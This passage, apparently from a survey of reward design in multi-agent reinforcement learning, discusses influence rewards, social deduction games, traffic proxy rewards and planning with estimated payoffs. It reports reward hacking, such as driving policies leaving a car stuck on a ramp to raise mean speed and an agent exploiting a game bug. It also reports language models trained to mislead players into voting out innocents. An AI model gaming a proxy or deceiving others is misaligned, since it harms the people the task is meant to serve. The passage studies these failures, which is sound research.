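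Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may influence others in a non-cooperative way. They say the result may depend on the game and on the balance between the agent's own reward and influence, and they point out that cooperation increased in two games where it is difficult. The returns support this claim for those two games but are little evidence about other games.

They also built a small test in which one agent is trapped in a box and another can either open it or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. After training, selfish agents never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. However, freeing the trapped agent was the most obvious way to influence it. The same reward could encourage an agent to shut a free neighbour in a box, but agents could not do that in this test.

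Jaques and colleagues have a stronger argument for rewarding influence through messages. A listener can ignore a message, and only its own reward trains its actions, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it. A speaker that lies will therefore lose its influence over time. They found that agents influenced more often also tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. This fits the argument, but influence and reward could also both be higher in runs where learning went better.

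This argument has limits. Jaques and colleagues say it may fail when agents meet only once, because a liar then has no influence to lose. A listener may also benefit from following a speaker that is usually right, so the speaker could lie occasionally and keep its influence. Helping the listener can also harm the group. In Harvest, a message that leads a listener to the last apple in a patch raises that listener's reward but ends the patch's supply for everyone.

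Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, add a check on whether the influence was useful. In one of their examples, two predators are chasing prey, and one makes the other change route so much that the capture goes worse. Their method predicts teammates' positions several steps ahead, with and without the agent's action, and calculates an influence score c from the difference. The bonus is then

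λ × κ × c

where κ lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when the team's reward and prospects after the step are better than expected, and close to 0 when they are worse. Harmful influence should therefore earn little.

All agents share the same κ at a given step, so an agent that got in the way can still receive a bonus if its teammates made the step a success. Yu and colleagues say that κ does not assign individual credit. They report average improvements over leading earlier methods of 26.9% on a set of simple movement games and 10.1% on StarCraft battles. The comparison on the movement games included the reward of Jaques and colleagues. Most of these tasks come with a team reward against which to check influence, but in Cleanup and Harvest a designer would have to add one and deal with the inequality it can bring.

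### Moving others towards the truth

In games with hidden roles, influence can also be judged by whether it helps other players find the true answer. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia et al., 2025) trains language models to play a version of Among Us, in which one player is an imposter who kills the others, called crewmates, and the crewmates discuss whom to vote out. Before the discussion and after every message, the game prompts each crewmate to say whom it would vote for. A message earns a reward if it makes the other crewmates more certain of who the imposter is.

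Sarkar and colleagues also trained the crewmates to predict the imposter after each message, because rewarding speakers would not help if listeners misunderstood them. The crewmates won about twice as often as with standard reinforcement learning, and they learned to accuse suspects and give evidence. A crewmate that confidently accused an innocent player would count as highly influential under Jaques and colleagues' formula, but would earn no reward in Sarkar and colleagues' setup.

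Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on several such games. In Werewolf, the good players try to vote out hidden werewolves. In Avalon, players approve or reject teams for missions that hidden evil players want to see fail.

Zhang and colleagues first gave one player a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. Training was unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to 0.88 and fell back to 0.38, and in Avalon it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. A win depends on many players' messages and votes, so it is hard to tell from the result which message helped. They saw the clearest improvement when they trained the Assassin in Avalon separately. The Assassin is an evil player who can win by identifying one particular good player, so the outcome depends mostly on a single inference.

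They then rewarded influence alone. In One Night Werewolf, a short version of the game, the model played the Minion, who knows the werewolf's identity and wants to protect it. The model targeted an innocent player and earned a reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The table gives the improvements over training.

| Model | Votes for the chosen target | Votes kept off the werewolf | Wins for the werewolf team |
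|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7% | +36.5% | +48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8% | +12.2% | +16.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8% | +3.4% | +5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2% | +3.4% | +6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1% | +3.3% | +4.1% |

Influence and winning rose together here, but the agents were being trained to get innocent players voted out. This is a real example of the objection to influence rewards, because the reward was for misleading others. Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion alone risks "effective but misaligned influence".

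Influence can also hurt the side using it. Zhang and colleagues gave different instructions to models playing the good side in Werewolf, without training them further. Telling Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others cut its win rate from 21% to 12%. Telling it to form explicit beliefs about the hidden roles raised its win rate to 30%, and giving it both instructions raised it to 34%. They attribute the drop to persuasive players who suspect the wrong person and lead the whole group to the wrong vote. But the other four models improved slightly or moderately with the influence instruction alone.

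### Social scores and winning

For full games, Zhang and colleagues combined the two skills in one reward:

λ₁ × reading + λ₂ × influence + λ₃ × game events − λ₄ × format errors − λ₅ × leaks

The reading term measures how accurately a player identifies the hidden roles. The influence term measures how far later votes and decisions move in the direction the player intended. For the good side in Werewolf, this means getting others to vote out a werewolf. Game events include removing an opponent or protecting a teammate. The last two terms penalise giving unreadable answers and illegally disclosing secret information. Zhang and colleagues recorded wins but left them out of the reward. One model controlled every player on the side being trained.

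| Game | Win rate | Reading score | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, six players | 0.25 to nearly 1.0 | 0.05 to 0.70 | 0.10 to above 0.60 |
| Werewolf, nine players | 0.10 to at least 0.95 | Rose, then fluctuated | Rose to about 0.70 |
| Avalon | Near 0 to 0.65–0.75 | Rose to 0.85–0.90 | Rose to nearly 1.0 |

The social scores loosely tracked winning. In nine-player Werewolf, the win rate kept rising while the reading score fluctuated. In Avalon, the influence score was almost perfect, yet the trained side still lost at least a quarter of its games.

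Two features of the reward make these results harder to interpret. It leaves out the final win but includes events such as removing a werewolf, and the good side wins by removing every werewolf. Also, one model plays the whole good side, so many of the players it influences are copies of itself, and it can raise its influence score by becoming either more persuasive or more willing to follow others. Zhang and colleagues do not report full-game training with reading, influence or game events alone, so their separate contributions are unknown.

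The paper also reports 178 ratings, on a five-point scale, of complete nine-player games. Half were for the model before training and half for the model after it, and the raters did not know which model had played. After training, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.70 for influence and coordination, and from 1.64 to 2.00 for human-like play. The paper attributes the ratings to invited human participants, but one of its checks excludes games where the opponent overlapped with "the evaluator model family", which suggests that a language model produced at least some of the ratings.

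In the most informative test, the trained good side played 100 games against each of nine different models as the werewolves, winning between 72% and 96% depending on the opponent. In the published figures, win rate across the nine opponents correlated at 0.91 with reading but only 0.49 with influence. Nine opponents are too few for a firm conclusion, but individual results show that more influence does not always come with more wins. Against Qwen-Turbo, other players followed the trained players' voting intentions 71.5% of the time, and the good side won 87 games. Against Qwen3.7-Max, they followed them only 62.5% of the time, but the good side won 94.

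## Average speed as a group reward for traffic

In the social deduction games, players could raise their influence score without winning more often. The average speed of traffic is a much simpler group measure, but a policy can also raise it without achieving the intended result. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded a driving policy for the average speed of all the cars on a road, although the goal was short commutes. Larger versions of the policy learned to raise the average by leaving a car stuck on the on-ramp.

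### The car that stopped merging

The cars drive on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most follow a fixed model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car ahead. One learned policy drives the autonomous cars, which have to merge from the ramp. It chooses each autonomous car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and its immediate neighbours.

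Here a single learner is rewarded for a group measure, whereas Cleanup and Harvest have groups of separate learners. The human-like cars never learn, so there are no conflicting incentives between learners and no credit to divide among them. Mean speed still resembles a team reward because it depends on every car.

Pan and colleagues trained policies of different sizes by varying the width and depth of the neural networks, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. Small policies merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp. Mean speed rose because the highway cars greatly outnumber the ramp cars and no longer had to brake for them. Mean commute time got much worse because passengers on the ramp were stuck there.

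When the policy network reached a certain size, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward dropped sharply, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They later chose a network with a single hidden layer of four units as an example of an acceptable policy for this task.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared policies on the same traffic task by total commute time, negated so that higher is better. The policy trained on mean speed scored about −57,400, roughly 25 times as bad as the −2,280 scored by a policy based on ordinary human driving. A policy trained directly on the true reward scored −930.

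### Five cars and their mean speed

Suppose four cars are on the highway and a fifth is on the ramp. Each has 10 km to go, and the measurement ends after an hour.

| | Speed if the fifth car merges | Commute | Speed if it stops | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each highway car | 80 km/h | 7.5 min | 100 km/h | 6 min |
| Fifth car | 60 km/h | 10 min | 0 km/h | 60 min, still on the ramp |
| Mean of all five | 76 km/h | 8 min | 80 km/h | 16.8 min |

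Mean speed rises by 4 km/h even though the fifth driver is stopped. A car's speed cannot fall below zero, so stopping this one lowers the average by at most 12 km/h, however long the driver waits. The driver's commute keeps getting longer, however, and the mean commute gets worse once that trip takes more than 16 minutes.

The number of cars on the highway matters too. Stopping the fifth car raises mean speed if the highway cars gain more than 60 km/h in total. If each gained only 10 km/h, there would have to be at least seven of them.

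Mean commute time is a better measure here, but it is also an average. With 40 highway cars instead of four, stopping the ramp car saves the highway drivers 60 minutes in total. The mean commute would improve even if the ramp driver's trip took an hour, and would get worse only if the trip took more than 70 minutes. A designer who wants nobody stranded has to include a term such as the longest commute in the reward.

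More recent designs for merging treat the ramp separately. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) uses the average speeds of the highway and the merging lane as two terms, and adds a penalty for time spent below a minimum speed. If a reward were the sum of the two averages, stopping the fifth car would lower it from 140 to 100, no matter how many cars were on the highway. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues on the main road before the merge and in the acceleration lane.

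### Wrong weights, wrong concept, too narrow a scope

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards across four environments and sorted the faults into three kinds.

"Misweighting" means that the reward includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong relative importance. A city that wants short commutes and low emissions might penalise acceleration because it burns fuel. If the penalty is too small, traffic is fast but wastes fuel. The weight of 0.3 in the prisoner's dilemma was the same kind of error, because it made the partner's payoff count too little.

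An "ontological" error replaces the intended concept with a different one, such as using mean speed in place of commute time. Another example is measuring how well a team of cooks works together by counting the ingredients they hand over, since two cooks could raise the count by passing the same onion back and forth.

A reward has an error of scope when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a policy can raise the measured speeds by pushing congestion onto local streets.

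These are the four traffic proxies:

| Fault in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall? | Was the change sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Mean speed in place of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those the change was sharp. It fell for three of the four conceptual errors, one of the four weighting errors, and the only error of scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of error, but weighting errors may plausibly do less harm because an underweighted concern still affects the reward, while a conceptual error can leave it out completely.

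One of the other environments, which simulates insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, shows that the label "true reward" also depends on someone's choice. Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the viewpoint of someone who struggles to pay. Their larger models reduced the risk but gave so much insulin that treatment cost more. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. A policy that spends freely to keep the patient healthy would score badly on the first study's true reward and well on the second's.

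### Why more capable policies did worse

Training compares strategies by their proxy reward alone. When a policy becomes able to carry out more strategies, the highest proxy reward it can reach stays the same or rises, but the true reward of the strategy that earns it can rise or fall.

In the five-car example, suppose a small network can learn only to merge smoothly or clumsily. Merging smoothly gives a higher mean speed and shorter commutes, so the proxy works well. A larger network can also learn to wait on the ramp, and training favours this because it raises mean speed from 76 to 80 km/h, although the mean commute more than doubles. The switch can be abrupt because a slightly higher proxy reward is enough to cause it, and it would be hard to predict from results with smaller networks.

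Pan and colleagues found similar effects when they changed other capabilities. In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In an Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A longer planning horizon can also let an agent find a harmful strategy whose payoff comes late.

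Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a hypothesis about language models that also fits the traffic case. They suggest that a reward compresses many concerns into one score, so very different behaviours can score the same, and that stronger optimisation pushes a policy towards whichever of them is easiest to reach. In traffic, for example, five cars at 80 km/h have the same mean speed as four at 100 km/h and one at zero.

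### When more optimisation does no harm

Greater capability helps when the strategies it makes possible score well on both the proxy and the true reward. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and earned more points. The proxy was still unsafe because some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

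One formal definition calls a proxy "hackable" if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a designer can't use this definition to determine whether the trained policy will do well or badly, because training might never reach either of the two policies.

A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward is limited evidence that optimizing the proxy will improve the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 runs of each policy they checked and found that true reward could fall even where the correlation was strongly positive. The correlation was negative only in the merging task. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation in the same task, but they measured it under human-like driving. When ordinary drivers are moving fast, the road is usually clear and commutes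 are short. They hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic data contains almost no examples of high average speed with long commutes.

Comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy did not reliably expose the problem either. Pan and colleagues measured how often such a comparison gave a harmful policy a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one. On the merging task, their three detectors did this 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

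### Staying close to ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues kept mean speed as the reward but subtracted a penalty when the policy spent time in situations that are rare in ordinary driving:

proxy return − λ × √χ²

For each situation, one squares the share of time the new policy spends in it and divides by the share under ordinary driving. χ² is the sum of these results minus 1. If ordinary drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp, √χ² is about 0.03 when the new policy spends 0.2% of its time stopped there, and about 15.8 when it spends half. In the theory, λ is larger when the proxy is less strongly correlated with the true reward.

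With this penalty, the policy scored −1,150 on commute time, twice as good as ordinary driving and close to the −930 of the policy trained on the true reward. Penalizing unusual actions, regardless of the situations they lead to, gave −1,290. Each figure is for the λ that gave the highest true reward among those Laidlaw and colleagues tried, but a designer who could measure the true reward that easily might not need the proxy.

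Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid using the true reward in this way. They assume only that the true reward correlates with the proxy at r under ordinary driving, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy is then √(1−r²)/r. At r = 0.3, the value they used for traffic, the weight is about 3.2, and at r = 0.9 it is about 0.5.

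A second version also uses a list of the features that could matter, but not their weights. For traffic, the list contained speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. Both versions had better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, but the second lost some of its advantage when the test rewards used features missing from the list, such as commute time. The second version can protect against wrong weights, but designers still have to identify the relevant features.

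### Learning a reward from whole episodes

Another approach is to judge a whole episode and let a learning system work out what to reward at each step. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) call their version Multi-Agent Reward Prediction in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* They tested it with five agents in a form of Harvest where a beam temporarily removes its target from the game.

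The process has three steps, which repeat throughout training:

1. The agents play, and a formula scores each complete episode on a group measure such as the total harvest.
2. A shared neural network, the reward model, learns from pairs of episodes. It sees what one agent observed and did at a single step and predicts a reward. Training adjusts it until the predicted rewards add up to more in the episode with the better score.
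3. Each agent trains on the rewards that the model predicts for its own steps.

If the predicted rewards add up to 12 in one episode and 10 in the other, the model gives the first a probability of e¹² / (e¹² + e¹⁰), or about 88%, of being better. Training gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in score.

Agents trained on their own reward with the PPO algorithm picked all the apples and never recovered. With the learned reward, they settled into sustainable picking. In the version that adds up all five agents' predicted rewards, the model learned to give a smaller reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours. Nobody programmed this rule, which matches how apples grow back in Harvest.

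A second version compares one agent's record from each episode and labels each record with the whole group's result, so an agent that stripped a patch during a good episode gets a good label. This version also led to sustainable picking, but its reward model did not clearly distinguish isolated apples from clustered ones.

The evidence is limited to five runs in one game, and the comparison does not include inequity penalties, influence rewards or a plain team average. Agents trained on their own reward with DQN, an older algorithm, did eventually learn restraint, but they took much longer, and Caftory and colleagues show only one run. The failure without the learned reward may therefore be partly due to PPO.

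The people who chose the formula for scoring episodes also chose the measure of success. When Caftory and colleagues scored episodes on total harvest alone, the second version achieved a good harvest, but equality steadily fell. When they multiplied the total by an equality score, equality stayed high. The system learned under both scores, but its training could not determine which one the designers should prefer.

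Even the combined measure can be higher when one agent gets nothing. The equality score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. If four agents collect 25 apples each and the fifth gets none, equality is 0.8 and the combined score is 100 × 0.8 = 80, whereas an equal split of 75 apples scores 75. In a group of 50, leaving one agent with nothing while the others share equally lowers the equality score by 0.02.

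Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that human judges would be noisier and less consistent than a formula. But people could object to an episode because of a problem that no formula had been designed to catch, such as a driver stuck on a ramp. The experiment did not test this.

### Letting a language model write the bonus

In Urgun and Gungor's Overcooked experiments, the language model wrote four bonus programs in the first round, received feedback on how each had worked, and wrote four more. Before training, an automatic check rejected programs that could give unlimited bonuses or different bonuses for the same input. A new pair of agents then trained with each remaining program for 21 iterations.

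The table shows the average task reward per episode, at 20 points for each soup delivered.

| Kitchen | No bonus | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The largest relative gains came in Coordination Ring, where agents easily block each other, and in Forced Coordination, where neither can make a soup alone. (The paper lists 0.15 soups per episode for Coordination Ring without a bonus. A reward of 13 implies 0.65, which also fits the "nearly 12-fold" increase that Urgun and Gungor report.)

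These results show that the bonuses helped, but not that a language model writes better ones than a person, because the comparison includes no handwritten bonus. It also compares the best of several programs with a single baseline. The reported variation is between test episodes, so it does not show how much results would differ if the agents were retrained with a new random seed.

Overcooked's designers chose deliveries as the measure to reward. Selecting programs by deliveries prevents a program from being chosen merely because agents can collect a lot of its bonus, but it cannot correct the task reward itself. If mean speed were the task reward on the merging road, the same procedure would favour a program that taught the car to stay on the ramp.

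### Stating the goal in words

Su and colleagues go further and argue that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete. They propose that people describe what they want in ordinary language. A language model would then turn the description into a reward and revise it based on how the agents behave.

Su and colleagues' main evidence is Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes reward programs for simulated robots. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Su and colleagues acknowledge that such work has focused on single agents and that direct multi-agent demonstrations are limited. They propose five experiments to test their thesis but have not run them. The first would compare machine-written and expert rewards on tasks that include traffic junctions, with ten training runs for each condition.

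A goal described in words can leave open how to measure it. Su and colleagues concede that "agents should cooperate" has many possible meanings and that different language models may turn it into different rewards. "Keep the traffic moving" could be measured by mean speed, mean commute time or the longest wait. In the five-car example, mean speed favours stopping the car on the ramp, while the other two measures favour letting it merge. If the language model chooses the measure, the people who wrote the instruction may not notice that a choice was made.

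Su and colleagues expect plain language to make such problems easier to spot, and one of their proposed experiments would test this. Sixty participants would predict agents' behaviour from either about 20 lines of reward code or a two-sentence description. The test would be useful, but even a reader told that a policy "maximises average speed" might not foresee the stopped car.

The proposal also uses a language model to judge the resulting behaviour, but this does not settle the question. Wang and colleagues warn that a reward based on an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots. The designers still need a way to check whether the system got it right. In the proposed experiment on changing goals, the language model would be told that safety is now paramount. Su and colleagues set the target for this new goal at 0.3 × speed + 0.7 × safety, with the weights chosen by hand.

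## Planning ahead on an estimate of a partner's payoff

Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator gave the policy an exact mean speed, but mean speed was the wrong thing to measure. Even when a social term uses the right quantity, such as a partner's payoff, its value may be inaccurate. Outside a simulation, an agent can seldom observe its partner's payoff, so it has to estimate that payoff. Errors in the estimate can add up when the agent plans by simulating several sequences of actions, summing the trained reward it predicts for each, and picking the sequence with the highest total.

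### How an error adds up over a plan

Suppose an agent knows its own rewards and where each plan leads, but its estimate of the social term is wrong by up to ε at each step. With a mixing weight of w, its trained reward is wrong by up to wε per step. Over a planning horizon of H steps, with later errors discounted by γ, the plan's value is wrong by at most

wε × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1)) = wε × (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

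An agent choosing between plans can lose up to twice its largest error in valuing a single plan. If it can misjudge each plan by up to 1, it might value the best plan at 9 when it is worth 10, and another at 9.2 when it is worth 8.2. It then picks the second plan and loses 1.8. It cannot lose more than 2, because a plan that is worse by more than 2 still looks worse after both errors.

The table gives the largest possible loss as a multiple of wε.

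| Planning horizon | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 2 |
| 3 steps | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 10 steps | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| 100 steps | 20.0 | 126.8 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 200 |

With w = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.99 and an unlimited horizon could lose up to 10. If the social term sums separate estimates for N−1 partners, each wrong by up to ε, the limit is N−1 times as high. In a group of five, it rises from 200wε to 800wε. A term that averages over the partners avoids this increase.

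These worst cases occur only if the agent underestimates the best plan and overestimates the chosen one by the full ε at every step. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. Errors that are independent across steps partly cancel out. If each has a standard deviation of σ, their discounted sum over an unlimited horizon at γ = 0.99 has a standard deviation of about 7σ, whereas a constant error of σ would add up to 100σ. But an agent usually applies the same model at every step, so it may well repeat the same error.

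Rewards also add up over a longer plan, so a longer horizon does not by itself make the error larger relative to the total. But it gives the agent more chances to be wrong about where the plan leads, which the calculation above ignores. If an agent mispredicts its partner's action 5% of the time, independently at each step, it has a 40% chance of making at least one wrong prediction within ten steps. After a wrong prediction, the agent may be adding up rewards from situations that will never arise.

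Predicting many partners also takes time. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that fight wildfires together and sometimes leave to refill. A robot that models every neighbour can simulate fewer possible futures in the time available, so it judges its plans less accurately. The robots in the study therefore model only some neighbours and assume that the rest choose each action in the same proportions.

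With 50 neighbours of one type, a robot has to model 34 to be 95% confident that its estimate of the share choosing each action is within 0.1 of the true share. To be within 0.2, it has to model 18. Eck and colleagues also prove a limit on how much value a robot loses by modelling only some neighbours. Their limits apply to errors in predicting what the neighbours will do, whereas ε above is an error in estimating how well the partners are doing.

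### Why the best-looking plan tends to disappoint

An agent with two possible actions has four plans over two steps and eight over three. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the agent's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. The highest estimate is still usually too high, because the agent selects the plan with the largest positive error.

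| Number of plans | Expected overestimate of the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.42 |

The overestimate is harmless if the plans really are equally good, but it can make the agent pass over a better plan whose value it knows accurately. Suppose the agent knows that a familiar plan is worth 10, while each unfamiliar plan is worth 9 and the agent's estimate of it has a standard deviation of 1. The agent wrongly picks an unfamiliar plan 16% of the time when there is one, 50% when there are four, and 75% when there are eight.

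In practice, plans that begin with the same actions share some of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller than these figures. Larger driving policies exploited the flaw in mean speed in a similar way.

### Judging another agent by one's own rewards

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested social reward terms based on estimates of other agents' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate other agents' rewards from what it sees them do. If eating an apple gave it a reward of 1, it assumes that another agent eating an apple also gets 1. When agents value things differently, the estimate reflects what the observer would have received in the other agent's place rather than what that agent actually received.

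Agents have to keep experiencing a reward to estimate it well. An agent that specialises in cleaning may stop eating apples, and its predictions of their value may then get worse. Mohamed and colleagues therefore keep retraining each agent's model on past steps where the agent received a reward. They also keep the social term off at the start of training, while the model learns.

A model that predicts a partner's reward correctly on average can still give the wrong social term. Suppose an agent has a smoothed reward of 5 and uses the inequity penalties with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Its only partner is equally likely to have a smoothed reward of 0 or 10. If the model predicts the average, 5, the penalty comes out as zero. The correct penalty is 25 for envy half the time and 0.25 for guilt the other half, an average of about 12.6.

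Each of these agents trains a critic, a network that predicts future return, rather than comparing explicit plans. If the estimated social term is added to the reward, a poor estimate affects both the agent's policy and its critic. Mohamed and colleagues also tried leaving the reward and critic unchanged and using the estimates only to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. Inequity penalties worked best in the reward, while a term that values others' gains did better when it affected only the strength of reinforcement.

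The version of the inequity penalties that worked best also looks ahead. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned little recently, although apples will soon grow for it. The observer therefore adds its critic's prediction of what it would earn from the other agent's position, multiplied by

(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ)

where λ sets how quickly the smoothed reward fades. This puts the prediction on the same scale as the smoothed reward, and it also shrinks errors. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the values that Demir and colleagues used for smoothing, a constant error of ε per step adds up to 100ε in the critic's prediction but only about 9ε after the multiplication.

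Mohamed and colleagues tested agents in Cleanup, Commons Harvest and Escape Room, a game in which some agents must pull a costly lever so that others can leave. In all three games, the best agents with estimated rewards had a higher collective return than selfish agents. In Cleanup and Escape Room, they matched agents that saw everyone's true rewards. When inequity penalties were used in Cleanup, they had a higher collective return than the agents that saw true rewards, and their worst-off agent earned more than twice as much.

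The estimates were weakest in Commons Harvest, because the large penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned and left it less accurate about apples. Agents with true rewards had the highest collective return there, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent. Better information about rewards therefore increased production without making the group as a whole better off.

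### Rewards that contain other agents' goals

An estimated payoff can itself depend on further estimates. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, combine two kinds of goal in one reward. A physical goal concerns the world, such as reaching a key. A social goal concerns another agent's estimated reward, so an agent that wants to help gives that reward a positive weight and one that wants to hinder gives it a negative weight. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the single-agent version of a Markov game.)

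The other agent may have social goals too. In a simplified form with two agents, A and B, that both use the weight w, A's reward at successive depths is

depth 0: A's physical reward

depth 1: A's physical reward + w × B's estimated physical reward

depth 2: A's physical reward + w × (B's estimated physical reward + w × A's physical reward as B estimates it)

At depth 2, A can value B's wish to help A. Tejwani and colleagues stop the recursion at a fixed depth.

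If each of A's estimates of a physical reward is off by at most ε, the error in A's reward is at most wε at depth 1 and wε + w²ε at depth 2. With w = 0.5, these limits are 0.5ε and 0.75ε, and the total never exceeds ε at any depth. With w = 1, each extra level can add another ε. These limits are for a single step, and a planner adds up the errors over its horizon.

Mistaking a partner that wants to hinder for one that wants to help can do more damage than misjudging how strongly it wants to do either. Suppose A has w = 0.5 and believes that B also puts a weight of 0.5 on A's success, but B wants to hinder A and its actual weight is −0.5. A then values its own success at 1.25 times its physical reward instead of 0.75 times. A may also leave a route open because it expects B to use it to help.

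### A prisoner's dilemma with a learned model of the partner

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues, 2026) separates how far ahead an agent plans from how much weight it gives its partner's payoff. Its agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and maximise Peysakhovich and Lerer's weighted sum, with weight λ on the partner's payoff. Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, describes the same objective as minimising "expected free energy" and adds a bonus for actions that reveal something about the partner.

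Each agent knows what its partner earns from every outcome, but it has to estimate how the partner will act and therefore which outcome will follow. It keeps many candidate descriptions of the partner, which differ in how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it responds to the agent's actions, how consistently it behaves, and how much it cares about the agent. After every round, the agent gives more weight to the descriptions that best predicted the partner's action.

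The agent then lists every sequence of actions up to its horizon and adds up the predicted trained rewards for each, without discounting. It chooses a sequence with some randomness, favouring those with high totals. It carries out only the first action and plans again in the next round.

Albarracin and colleagues paired a planning agent with a partner that had the same λ but looked only one step ahead. Mutual cooperation here is the share of 100 rounds in which both agents cooperated, averaged over 20 runs.

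| λ of both agents | Planner looks 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.141 |
| 0.4 | 0.529 | 0.478 | 0.461 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Longer planning slightly reduced cooperation at λ = 0.3 and 0.4, where cooperation was possible but unreliable, and made almost no difference at 0.5 and above. The weight λ mattered much more than the planning horizon. Among one-step planners, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 cut mutual cooperation from 0.829 to 0.195.

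Planning further ahead had the opposite effect against a partner that played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous action. At λ = 0.3, looking two steps ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation rate from 0.470 to 0.947 and its average payoff from 2.373 to 2.928, close to the 3 that constant mutual cooperation would bring. These averages come from ten runs of 60 rounds.

### Why foresight helped with one partner and hurt with another

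The planner's four two-step plans show why the gain occurs. The table gives each plan's total trained reward at λ = 0.3, excluding the bonus for information, when the agent expects its partner to cooperate in the current round.

| Plan | Partner copies the agent's last action | Partner cooperates regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| Cooperate, then defect | 6.5 | 6.5 |
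| Defect, then cooperate | 5 | 6.5 |
| Defect, then defect | 4.5 | 7 |

A one-step planner compares 3 for cooperating with 3.5 for defecting, so it defects whether its partner plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates. A two-step planner facing tit-for-tat also accounts for the fact that defecting now makes the partner defect next time, so its best plan starts with cooperation. If the partner always cooperates, defecting has no such consequence, and planning further ahead does not change the first action.

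Albarracin and colleagues used the agent's learned model to estimate how strongly a partner responds to the agent's actions. They took the partner's predicted chance of cooperating after the agent cooperates and subtracted its predicted chance of cooperating after the agent defects. The difference was about 0.99 for tit-for-tat and between −0.005 and 0.08 for the other fixed strategies they tested. Agents with the same λ also responded only weakly to each other. At λ = 0.3, the correlation between one agent's action and its partner's next action was −0.076, so the planner gained no future cooperation by cooperating.

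Albarracin and colleagues conclude that planning depth "magnifies the consequences encoded by the opponent model". This fits both results, although the planner's bonus for information also accumulates over the horizon. They say a separate test is needed to measure the bonus's effect.

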